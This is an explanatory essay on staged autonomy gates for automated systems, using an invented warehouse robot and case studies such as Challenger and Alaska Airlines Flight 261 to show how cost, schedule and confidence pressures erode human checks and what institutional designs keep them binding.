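# How cost, schedule and confidence pressures weaken staged autonomy gates, and which institutional designs keep them binding

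## What a staged autonomy gate is

A staged autonomy gate is a decision point at which an automated system gets more independence only if it meets criteria written down beforehand. Organisations use such gates when they want a machine to take over work that people do now, but do not yet know whether it is good enough. They let the machine work under supervision, record how it performs, compare the record with the criteria, and then decide whether to remove some of the supervision. Makers of driverless cars, trading firms, hospitals and airlines use gates of this kind. The organisation that judges the system often also pays for the supervision, so it saves money when it removes some of it.

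A complete gate has six parts: a stage, a set of operating conditions, a criterion with a pass mark, a body of evidence, a gate holder and a rule for reversal. An invented example shows what each part does.

### The six parts in a warehouse

A company buys a robot that carries crates from the shelves to the packing tables. For now, a supervisor follows it with a stop button, but the company wants the robot to work alone.

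| Part | What it settles | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | What the system does alone, and which human check remains | Stage 1: a supervisor watches every trip. Stage 2: nobody watches. |
| Operating conditions | Where, when and on what the system may work | Aisles 1 to 12, night shift, crates up to 30 kg |
| Criterion and pass mark | The measure, and the value it must reach | Fewer than 1 stop by the supervisor per 1,000 trips |
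| Evidence | The record that goes up against the pass mark | 8,000 supervised trips in those aisles at night, on the software that stage 2 will use |
| Gate holder | Who may open, refuse or close the gate | The site's safety manager, who does not report to the head of operations |
| Rule for reversal | What sends the system back a stage | Three collisions or dropped crates within any 1,000 trips, or any change of software |

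Over the 8,000 trips, the supervisor presses the button 3 times. That is 0.375 stops per 1,000 trips, well under the pass mark of 1. Because the low rate could be partly luck, the safety manager also calculates a 95% upper bound on the true rate, which is about 0.97 per 1,000. This is also under the pass mark, though only just, so the gate opens and the supervisor moves to other work.

If nobody has defined the stages of autonomy, "supervised" can come to mean one person watching ten robots, or one person in the next room with a screen. The head of operations can then go from close supervision to almost none without reaching a gate.

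If nobody has written down the operating conditions, the robot may end up on the loading dock in the daytime, among forklifts and delivery drivers on foot. Its 8,000 trips were in quiet aisles at night, so they don't show how it would perform there.

A missing pass mark is easier to overlook, because the gate still has a measure and so looks complete. Three stops in 8,000 trips is a low number, but someone in a hurry to have the robot work alone could say the same of three in 800. Published schemes often leave the pass mark blank on purpose. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies, has a table of readiness stages in which one gate opens on "low rejection" of the agent's output over a set period, and the users choose the thresholds. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which offers laboratories a 100-point readiness scorecard, proposes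 no universal numerical thresholds either. This is reasonable, since an error rate that is tolerable in one laboratory may be unacceptable in another, but each laboratory then has to set the number itself before the results arrive. The pathology scorecard does include one rule worth copying: a high score in one domain cannot make up for an unmet critical requirement in another.

Even with a measure and a pass mark, a gate can lack sufficient evidence. Suppose the company ends its count after 500 trips with no stops. The observed rate of zero passes, but a robot that needs 2 stops per 1,000 trips, double what the gate allows, would complete 500 trips without one about 37% of the time.

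Without a gate holder, the gate opens unless someone objects, and in a busy warehouse nobody will. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a design for AI agents that earn independence one skill at a time, addresses this by not letting the agent promote itself. Each promotion needs both evidence that the agent is competent at that skill and a recorded authorisation by a human. The record identifies who made the decision, but it does not guarantee that this person was free to refuse, so the warehouse gives the job of gate holder to someone outside the operations department.

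The rule for reversal is probably the easiest part to forget, because everyone is focused on getting through the gate. In the warehouse it also needs its own measure. Once the supervisor has left, nobody is there to press the stop button, so the company loses the measure that opened the gate. It has to count collisions and dropped crates instead, or stage 2 becomes permanent by default. Under *The Digital Apprentice*, a skill drops back automatically when quality falls. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for teams of coding agents, an agent loses its level when a metric passes its threshold, for example after an upgrade of the underlying model. A person should have to approve each move up, but requiring approval to move down would make the reversal wait for someone who must explain the lost output to their boss. Reversal can also be partial. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of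 AI in joint-replacement surgery, recommends setting triggers in advance for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool.

### The usual stages in four industries

In California, a manufacturer of driverless vehicles first tests them with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially. Under the rules the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it drives.

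In **algorithmic trading**, a program sends orders to an exchange with no person approving each one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a firm to test the program away from live markets and check that it works with the exchange's systems. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its release. The program goes live within preset limits on the instruments it trades, its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses.

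*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements for clinical AI: the tool runs silently and nobody acts on its output; staff review each output before use; the tool acts first and staff review afterwards; or the tool does the task at scale and escalates only the cases that meet set criteria. The paper warns that these are not necessarily successive stages, and that it may be right to keep many tools at review before use.

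In aircraft maintenance, sensors and software first give mechanics extra information while scheduled inspections continue unchanged. The next step is a maintenance credit, which *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) describes as the regulator's approval to let monitoring change the scope or interval of a scheduled task. The US FAA's guidance, *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), does not allow the system to replace a Required Inspection Item, a check that the rules reserve for an authorised inspector. It also warns airlines that they may have to return to the manual task when data are missing.

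### Why a human check can weaken while it stays in place

In all four industries, the early stages depend on people to catch the system's mistakes. The mistakes they catch are also much of the evidence for the next gate, so it matters a great deal whether they keep catching them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, where the person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the person makes a mistake by following the system. A related problem is complacency, where a person pays less attention because they assume, without good grounds, that the system is working properly.

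The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues ran the classic experiments on complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. Each participant steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participant was supposed to notice and fix any that the software missed. In one group the software's reliability stayed constant, with 14 of the 16 faults caught for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the other group it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

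The people with changeable software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with steady software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the software's fault detection, and the steady group improved but still did not catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a follow-up with 40 people, found the same gap after about 20 minutes. The gap vanished when watching the gauges was the participants' only task, and both groups then detected faults very well.

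People whose software caught 14 of 16 faults did no worse than people whose software caught 9, so within that range constant reliability dulled attention, whatever its level. The researchers' explanation, taken from the psychologist Ellen Langer, is that people form an early judgement of how a device behaves and stop revising it if they keep encountering the device in the same way. A system that is almost always right gives them very little reason to revise that judgement. The researchers suspected that complacency would persist at 99% reliability and above, which seems likely, but they did not test this.

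Errors of commission can be just as large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and erred often, so these figures will not carry over to a real clinic, but they suggest that expertise alone does not protect a reviewer.

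The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

In the warehouse example, 8,000 trips take 40 shifts at 200 trips a shift. A supervisor who presses the button 3 times in that period does so about once every 13 shifts, so her attention would very likely wander. Suppose the company also gives her packing to do while she supervises, like the participants who also had a joystick to operate, and she now notices only one dangerous move in four. The robot makes 12 dangerous moves and she stops 3. In the other 9, it takes a blind corner too fast, but nobody is there. The log shows 3 stops in 8,000 trips, so the robot passes. It should have failed, because its real rate is 1.5 dangerous moves per 1,000 trips.

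Worse supervision can therefore make the record look better. Poursoltan and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in hospitals, where a doctor who barely edits an AI's drafts may have an accurate tool or may not be reading closely. They propose having someone adjudicate discrepancies between the AI and its human reviewers, because the reviewers also make mistakes. In one study they cite, nearly half of the discrepancies were due to human error. The warehouse could similarly have a second person review camera footage of a sample of trips. Otherwise, the human check still has the same supervisor, button and manual page as on the first day, but the supervisor does much less checking.

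### Three pressures on a gate

Nobody in the warehouse decided to make the gate easier to pass, but people often have a reason to. They may lower the pass mark, skip the gate or let practice drift gradually from the written rule. Cost pressure is the incentive to spend less money and labour on gates and human checks, and the company bought a robot largely to save the supervisor's wages. Schedule pressure is the incentive to pass a gate by a date unrelated to readiness, such as the start of the Christmas rush. Confidence pressure is the tendency to treat a record without accidents as stronger evidence of safety than it is, and an inattentive supervisor adds to it by failing to log dangerous moves.

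## How gates weaken, and how to tell erosion from justified relaxation

An organisation can make a gate easier to pass without changing the wording of its criterion. In the first six rows of this table, the company weakens the gate for its warehouse robot, and in the last row it skips the gate.

| How the gate fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Lower pass mark | The company allows 2 stops per 1,000 trips instead of 1. |
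| Easier evidence | Trips with empty crates now count towards the 8,000. |
| Wider operating conditions under an old approval | The robot passed in aisles 1 to 12 and now also works on the loading dock. |
| Standing exception | To get an urgent hospital order out, the manager lets the robot run alone for one night, then renews the permission every week for a year. |
| Thinner human check | One supervisor now watches four robots. |
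| Redefined incident | Supervisors no longer log a stop if the robot was moving slowly. |
| Bypass | The head of operations switches the robot to unsupervised mode, and nobody looks at the record. |

Lowering the pass mark is the easiest of these to spot, because the old and new numbers are both on file. Reducing human checks or redefining an incident is much harder to spot, because it changes the count that people would look at. Suppose the supervisor presses the stop button ten times in a trial, seven of them while the robot is moving slowly. If low-speed stops no longer count, the recorded rate falls by 70% even though the robot drives exactly as it did before.

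Widening a robot's operating conditions is close to bypassing the gate. The robot has an approval, but it has never passed a gate for work on the loading dock. Standing exceptions tend to start with a decent reason, such as an urgent hospital order that justifies taking a risk for one night. By the tenth renewal, that order has long since shipped, and the manager is only deciding whether to stop something that seems to work.

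### A test for justified relaxation

Some loosening is a good idea. People write the first criteria before they have seen the system at work, so they guess, and they often guess cautiously. If the organisation never revises those guesses, it wastes its supervisors' time. Relaxation is justified when relevant new evidence supports it and a rule allows for it, and four questions help to establish whether that is so:

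1. Did the organisation write the rule for loosening before it saw the results?
2. Is the evidence new, and does it bear on the risk that the criterion guards against?
3. Did someone make the decision who gains nothing from a faster route?
4. Can the organisation reverse the step, and has it settled what would make it do so?

Two invented firms, Ash and Birch, buy the same robot and plan the same 12-week supervised trial. Both end it after six weeks, when each robot has made 6,000 trips with one stop.

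Before the trial, Ash wrote a rule that the trial could finish at six weeks if the 95% upper bound on the stop rate was below 0.8 per 1,000 trips. That is stricter than the usual pass mark of 1, because a robot with two chances to pass is more likely to pass by luck. One stop in 6,000 trips gives an upper bound of 0.79. The safety manager, whose bonus does not depend on output, approves the change and keeps the supervisor available for another six weeks, to return if the robot has a collision.

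Birch has promised a customer that its robot will work alone from 1 December. In the sixth week, the head of operations realises that the full trial would run past that date. The head of operations then reviews the record, finds it good and halves the trial, and the supervisor starts a new job in another building on Monday.

The two robots may well be equally safe, and Birch's record would have passed under Ash's rule. But with three stops instead of one, the upper bound would have been about 1.3, and Ash would have carried on with the trial. Birch would probably still have gone ahead, because it would have had the same customer and date, and three stops in 6,000 trips also sounds low. Birch has new and relevant evidence, but it fails on the other three questions. The test applies to the firm's decision, so a firm can fail it and still turn out to have a safe robot.

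Sometimes good evidence turns up that nobody foresaw. For example, Ash might fit a sensor that detects people around corners and have no rule that covers it. Ash can then write a rule and apply it only to later trips. This takes a few more weeks, but it stops Ash from choosing a rule to suit results it already has.

### Four accounts of drift

Birch made one large cut with a date in mind. Gates can also weaken by drift, in which practice moves away from a standard in small steps that each seem reasonable. In *Drifting into failure*, Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013) connect drift to an older theory of man-made disasters, in which an accident follows an "incubation period" of gradually rising risk that hardly anyone recognises. The four best-known accounts of drift concern space shuttles, ferries, fighter aircraft and an airliner. None concerns a gate for an automated system, so they apply to such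 gates only by analogy.

The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 with its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nine years studying the loss. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book of the same name, she found that nobody broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The book (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) rejects the popular explanation that managers, under pressure to launch, knowingly overrode the engineers.

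Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly redefine a sign of danger as acceptable. When O-ring erosion appeared, NASA would formally acknowledge the danger, engineers would review the evidence, and NASA would formally accept the risk and fly the shuttle. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had accepted became part of the case for the next flight. NASA also made what the table calls a standing exception by waiving its O-ring requirements so that a shuttle could fly with minimal erosion, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts.

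In *The Columbia Accident*, a presentation to the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Vaughan (2003) explained why nobody stopped the trend. NASA had dissolved one safety unit and cut safety staff. Its most serious hazard category held 978 items at one point, so managers could not easily tell which mattered most. Because of the schedule, NASA sometimes launched the next shuttle before it had finished researching a hardware problem.

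In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model in which work takes place within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. These variations do not cancel out, because managers push for lower cost and workers look for less effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

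People rarely notice that boundary getting closer, because dangerous workplaces have overlapping defences. When one fails, another usually holds and nothing visible happens. The risk of one person's shortcut also depends on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people handled its cargo, passenger numbers, timetable, crew patterns and choice of port. Each was trying to cut costs, and none could see the combined effect.

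Rasmussen was sceptical of some obvious remedies. If an organisation widens the safety margin, people will very likely adapt and use it up. A safety campaign counters cost pressure only while it continues. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it.

In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, attributes the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

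*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's theory as a cycle with four stages. Planners, with the worst case in mind, write detailed rules that tie many units together. The units follow the rules at first but find most of them unnecessary on an ordinary day. Each unit then adapts the rules to its own work, and this goes well for a long time. Finally, a rare situation makes the units depend on one another while each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. In the warehouse, the night supervisor might stop checking a blind corner because packers never walk there at night, while the packers start to walk there because a supervisor always checks it.

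After the accident, the planners tend to write even tighter rules, and the cycle starts again. The aviation consultant Bob Baron describes an airline that tried to return to its original standard immediately after an accident and warns that organisations drift away again over time.

Sidney Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a mechanism in its tail broke. A nut moved up and down a long screw, the jackscrew, to tilt the horizontal tail, and without enough grease the nut's thread wore away. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces how the time between lubrications grew:

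| Date | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (every 8 months, with no limit on hours) |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the lubrication interval by more than about 60%, but by 1996 it was roughly eight times the original. Three of the increases happened because the airline spaced its routine checks further apart, and lubrication was tied to those checks. The last change also switched the limit's unit to months, although the screw wears with flying.

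A separate check measured the play between nut and screw, a sign of thread wear. The manufacturer recommended this check every 3,600 hours, but by 1996 Alaska's interval was about 9,550. At the aircraft's last check, in 1997, the play was exactly at the limit of 0.040 inches. A later measurement was more favourable, and the airline put the aircraft back into service with the same parts six days after the first reading.

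Dekker calls this "drift into failure", a slow movement of operations towards the edge of what is safe. He traces it mainly to the conflict between staying safe and staying in business. The airline can immediately measure the time and money that a longer interval saves, but nobody can easily measure how much safety it gives up. What counted as an incident also changed. Before 1985, a missed check at 2,500 hours could have been one, but by 1996 a gap of that length was well within the approved schedule, so there was nothing to report.

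Vaughan, Snook, Rasmussen and Dekker agree that normal people doing normal work can produce an accident, but they disagree about what changes. For Vaughan, the official standard loosens through reviews that follow proper procedure. For Snook, the written rule stays the same while people gradually stop following it. Rasmussen measures movement against the real limit of safe work, which may be far from any written rule. In Dekker's case, manufacturers, airlines and regulators keep renegotiating the rule itself, so there is no fixed standard to depart from.

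An auditor who reads only the paperwork could find NASA's waivers but would miss the habits of the units in Iraq. One who compares practice with the current rule could find those habits but would see nothing wrong with a jackscrew interval of 2,550 hours. To find a problem in the rule itself, the auditor has to compare it with the original rule and ask what evidence justified the change.

The accounts also differ on causes. In Rasmussen's model, the main causes are cost and effort. In Snook's theory, drift can happen without a shortage of money if rules fit daily work badly. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, which compares three of the accounts, attributes Dekker's version to complexity, in which many small, locally sensible decisions add up to a risk that nobody chose. Vaughan gives more weight to culture and organisational structure. A budget that protects the safety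 staff would therefore help much more with the drift Rasmussen describes than with the kind Snook describes.

### The drift argument and its objections

The common core of these accounts is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Criteria include a safety margin.
2. Small departures from them therefore usually cause no harm.
3. People take the absence of harm as evidence that the departure was safe.
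4. The departure becomes the baseline from which people judge the next one.
5. So the margin shrinks, and nobody sees it shrink.

Invented figures show how this could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the company could tolerate 3 dangerous moves per 1,000 trips but sets the pass mark at 1 to be safe. Each year it buys a new robot model that just misses the mark, and it loosens the mark by 25% to let the model through. The mark goes to 1.25, 1.56, 1.95, 2.44 and then 3.05, so five small changes use up the whole margin.

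At 200 trips a night, the robot makes 73,000 trips a year. If one dangerous move in 100 injures someone, the original mark allows 0.73 injuries a year, and the first loosening adds about 0.18. That is one extra injury every five and a half years, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. After the fifth loosening, the mark allows 2.2 injuries a year, three times the original. Managers would probably notice the increase if they compared it with the first year, but each compares it with the year before.

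#### Was the margin too large to begin with?

Criteria usually include a margin. Bisbey notes that the people who write procedures provide for the worst case, partly to avoid blame later. If the margin was too generous, reducing it may be sound learning. The manufacturer recommended an interval of 300 to 350 hours when it launched the aircraft, before airlines had much experience with it, and a somewhat longer interval might have been safe. Rasmussen argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, which is likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. He also points out that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that many of their departures are rational given the workload.

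The reply depends on the word "known". After about a year of flying, the manufacturer received reports that the thread was wearing much faster than predicted, so the early evidence did not support longer intervals. Later evidence could have changed that, but Dekker reports that nobody required technicians to record the play they measured and that the manufacturer showed no interest in the numbers. The airline could not tell how much margin was left, so the extensions fail on evidence. They do better on who decided, because the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks, but outside approval is worth little if the approver has no data either.

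#### Would drift turn up anywhere one looked?

Small departures usually cause no harm. The more serious problem is that researchers study drift by starting with an accident and working backwards. Bisbey acknowledges that everything known about practical drift in 2014 came from reactions to accidents. Other organisations may have drifted just as far without an accident and gone unstudied. Dekker, in an article on human error, similarly writes that organisations have "messy interiors" whether or not they are heading for an accident. An investigator who finds drift behind a crash might therefore have found just as much at an airline that never crashed.

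*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) offers a partial answer, though in defence of another theory of accidents. A cause is sufficient if it always produces the outcome, and necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it. Hopkins argues that people can prevent accidents without predicting them if they find the necessary causes that someone could have controlled. Other aircraft may have flown safely with the same lubrication interval, which would show that the interval was not sufficient to cause a crash, but it could still have been a necessary cause.

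This is a good answer for an investigator but not much help to a gate holder, who has to decide today whether to allow a small departure and needs to know how often such departures end badly. Neither accident studies nor simulations can provide that number. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* shows that a computer model of the pressures Rasmussen described reproduces drift towards the boundary, so the mechanism is coherent, but we don't know how common it is. To find out, researchers would have to choose a set of organisations before knowing which will have accidents, record their waivers and rule changes, and then see which ones have accidents.

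#### Does the pattern appear only in hindsight?

An absence of harm is some evidence of safety, though weak evidence when harm would be rare anyway. NASA's engineers had further evidence, because they analysed the damage after each flight, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that their repeated fixes seemed to work. In 1985, they faced many warnings, most of which led to nothing, and the one that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight.

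However, they could compare the O-rings with the design without knowing what would later happen to Challenger. The erosion was worse than the design allowed for, and on one flight in 1985 hot gas got past the primary ring to the backup for the first time. When a part behaves in a way that its designers had ruled out, their understanding of it is wrong somewhere, which is a reason not to treat a safe return as proof of safety.

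Hindsight also affects the choice of baseline. Someone who knows about the Alaska crash can take 300 hours as the correct interval and treat every later figure as a step towards disaster. Dekker warns that the holes in a system's defences are easy to find after an accident and hard to see from the inside. But each new interval had a date and a number before the crash, so in 1996 anyone with the full history could have compared 2,550 hours with 300 and asked what the airline had learned about wear in the meantime. Without wear records, they could not have known whether 2,550 hours was too long. Hindsight is therefore a good reason not to treat the people involved as reckless, but a gate holder who compares every later request with the original criterion is still much less likely to let an exception become the new normal.

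#### Did really nobody see it?

This conclusion is too strong, because some people at NASA did see the margin shrinking. After a January 1985 launch that followed three very cold nights, one engineer inspected the boosters and found the grease around the O-rings charred black. He suspected the cold but could not show a correlation, because the rings did not erode on every flight and even a piece of lint could cause damage. On the evening before Challenger's launch, with record cold in the forecast, he could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness in our data base". Vaughan told the Columbia board that in NASA's culture this counted as an emotional argument because it lacked hard numbers.

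The safety margin shrinks without anyone in authority measuring it. A gate should put the burden of proof on the people who want to open it. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait instead had to prove that launching was dangerous, and the missing data on cold O-rings counted against them.

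## Cost pressure: human checks and automation in aircraft maintenance

The engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch lacked the numbers to prove their case. Anyone who defends a human check against a budget cut has much the same trouble, because budgets list the cost of the check but not the accidents it kept from happening.

Suppose an inspection costs an airline $500 and, once in 20,000 times, finds a dangerous defect that would have caused a $50 million loss. Each inspection then saves an average of $2,500 ($50 million divided by 20,000). A manager who runs 200 inspections a year spends $100,000 to save an average of $500,000.

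The manager will almost never see that saving, though. The chance that at least one of the 200 inspections finds the defect is 1 − (19,999/20,000)²⁰⁰, or about 1%. Over ten years the chance is about 10%, so about nine in ten managers would spend $1 million on inspections that never find the defect. A manager who halves the inspections saves $50,000 a year for certain and adds about half a percentage point to the chance of an accident that year. The same arithmetic applies to other human checks on rare dangers, including the second operator whom Uber removed from its test cars.

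Ten clean years don't show that the inspection is useless, either. Suppose a sceptic in the finance department thinks the defect is ten times rarer than the manager does, so that each inspection is worth only $250. The manager's 2,000 inspections would all come back clean about 90% of the time at the manager's rate of one defect in 20,000 inspections, and about 99% of the time at the sceptic's rate of one in 200,000. Both expect a clean record, so it hardly helps to decide between them. A hundred managers who pooled their records would expect about one find a year at the manager's rate, and could settle the argument much sooner.

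The sceptic may be right, in which case the airline is wasting its money. Too many checks can also do harm, because mechanics sometimes damage parts they have to move or open. Airlines therefore need a way to inspect less often when the evidence supports it.

### How an airline lengthens an interval

An airline's maintenance schedule lists tasks and how often mechanics must do them, in flight hours, flights or months. Airlines bundle many of these tasks into packages, such as a frequent, light "A check" and a much heavier "C check" every year or so. A reliability programme is a set of rules an airline follows to change this schedule based on its own operating records.

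The FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018, last updated July 2026) explains how this works in the United States. Airlines do not need a reliability programme, but once the FAA has accepted one, the airline can change most maintenance intervals without asking first, and the FAA can review the changes afterwards. The FAA approves the rule for loosening intervals, and the airline acts as gate holder each time it uses the rule.

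An airline cannot use its programme to relax an airworthiness directive (a legally binding safety order) or an airworthiness limitation set when the FAA certified the design. It also cannot delete tasks that guard against failures that directly affect safety, although it can schedule many of them less often.

For the rest, the airline needs evidence from checks done close to the full interval. Suppose mechanics must inspect a pump every 7,500 hours and the airline wants to extend the interval to 9,000. A clean inspection at 4,000 hours shows very little about the pump's condition at 7,500. The FAA therefore uses a measure called task yield, the actual interval divided by the permitted one. An inspection at 7,100 hours has a yield of 94.7%. The inspections in the analysis should average at least 90%, and none should fall below 80%. A defect found early still counts, because it may mean that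 the current interval is already too long.

The airline also may not use only the data that suit it. If it cites a manufacturer's new schedule to lengthen some intervals, it must give equal consideration to the changes that shorten others. Its sample of aircraft must represent the fleet, including the aircraft that fly most. For lubrication, the main evidence should be the amount of grease used, a trial at the proposed interval, or the wear a workshop finds when it takes the part apart.

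These rules do well on the first two questions in the test for justified relaxation, since the airline writes its rule in advance and the evidence has to be relevant to the task. They do less well on who decides, because that is usually a board inside the maintenance organisation, whose members also have to keep aircraft flying at an acceptable cost. They are also weak on reversal. A longer interval normally takes effect as soon as the airline approves it, but a shorter one can wait until the next check due under the old interval if the airline judges that the problem is not urgent.

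### Alaska Airlines flight 261

The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261 is a precedent for what can happen when an airline relaxes human checks. The case did not involve automation, since mechanics greased the jackscrew and measured its wear by hand throughout. All 88 people on board died, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2003) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States and is independent of the FAA.

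Its full report, the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), lists every change to the two intervals that mattered:

| Date | Task | New interval | Justification offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Lubrication | 700 hours | Part of the original programme |
| March 1985 | Wear check | 5,000 hours | Part of the original programme |
| March 1987 | Lubrication | 500 hours (shorter) | Not stated |
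| July 1988 | Lubrication | 1,000 hours | Investigators could not establish any |
| By July 1988 | Wear check | 26 months, about 6,400 hours | No information on any documents |
| February 1991 | Lubrication | 1,200 hours | Investigators could not establish any |
| December 1994 | Lubrication | 1,600 hours | Investigators could not establish any |
| April 1996 | Wear check | 30 months, about 9,550 hours | Maintenance records of five aircraft |
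| July 1996 | Lubrication | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | The manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |

This differs slightly from Dekker's history. The airline first shortened the lubrication interval to 500 hours and then doubled it in 1988, so one step was much larger than Dekker's dates suggest.

The NTSB holds the airline responsible for the extensions and the FAA responsible for approving them. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Alaska Airlines accepted the last change to the lubrication schedule. For the last change to the wear check, the airline sent the FAA a package of data, and the FAA approved the change about a month later.

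That package covered five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. The airline reviewed the unplanned defects that mechanics had recorded during C checks and, on that basis, lengthened the interval for the whole C check from 13 months to 15. Nobody examined the wear check separately. The review did identify two other lubrication jobs that needed shorter intervals. But mechanics would not necessarily have recorded a defect for a jackscrew that was wearing fast but still within limits. Five aircraft is also a small sample for detecting a rare problem. If 3 aircraft in 40 had a fast-wearing jackscrew, a random sample of five would include none of them about two times in three.

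The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 30 months or about 7,200 flying hours, whichever came first. The airline adopted only the 30-month limit, so the interval between checks could also exceed what the manufacturer recommended. Because the airline's aircraft were flying more each month than before, extending the interval by 15% in months extended it by nearly 50% in flying hours.

The justification for the last lubrication change was weaker than it first appears. The airline's 2,550-hour interval was well inside the manufacturer's 3,600, but the industry group behind the 3,600-hour figure had not considered the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the increase. The FAA official who chaired the review board testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval, but also that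 nobody had analysed the affected tasks one by one. The airline was relying on the manufacturer's figure, which rested partly on airlines' records of few problems.

#### Did the longer intervals cause the crash?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the jackscrew's nut, which had worn excessively because it was not lubricated enough. It named both extended intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. It also blamed the design, which had no backup to prevent a catastrophe if the nut's threads failed.

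Nationwide inspections after the crash give good reason to doubt that the lubrication interval alone ruined the jackscrews. According to the Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), Alaska had reportable problems on 6 of its 34 aircraft of this type. US Airways had none on 62, though it used the same 2,500-hour interval.

The NTSB's explanation is that the longer interval left no margin for a missed lubrication. Most of Alaska's jackscrews did well on 2,550 hours, so grease could last that long if mechanics applied it properly. On the accident aircraft, mechanics had missed or botched at least the last lubrication and probably earlier ones. With lubrication due every 500 hours, they could miss four in a row and still grease the jackscrew after 2,500 hours. At 2,550 hours, a single miss extends the gap to 5,100 hours, far beyond what the fleet's record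 could support. US Airways may simply have had fewer missed or botched lubrications.

The wear check should have caught the resulting wear, but the airline had lengthened the interval between checks too. The accident aircraft flew almost 9,000 hours after its last check, while the nut wore at about twelve times the expected rate. Under the manufacturer's limit, mechanics would have had to measure it again 1,800 to 2,000 hours before the crash. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blames the combination of missing lubrication and the long gap between wear checks. However, Boeing had taken over the manufacturer and so had an interest in blaming the airline.

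The two extensions therefore made each other worse, because less frequent lubrication made fast wear more likely and less frequent wear checks made it less likely that anyone would notice. An airline that reviews each interval separately can miss this, since each extension looks tolerable if the other interval stays the same.

The NTSB also concluded more generally that a lack of maintenance history does not justify extending the interval between critical maintenance tasks. Few people had reported trouble with jackscrews, and the airline and the FAA apparently took this as a reason to inspect them less often.

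#### Was it cost pressure?

In its formal findings, the board did not explain why the airline wanted longer intervals or mention cost. The closest evidence is a statement by board member John Goglia, with which the other three members agreed. He wrote that the airline had expanded rapidly to become more profitable, and that pressure to keep aircraft on schedule had strained its maintenance facilities. This is the considered view of people who had seen all the evidence, but it is weaker evidence than a document showing that a manager gave up a check to save money. Longer intervals save labour and time on the ground, so cost is a very plausible motive, but it is still an inference.

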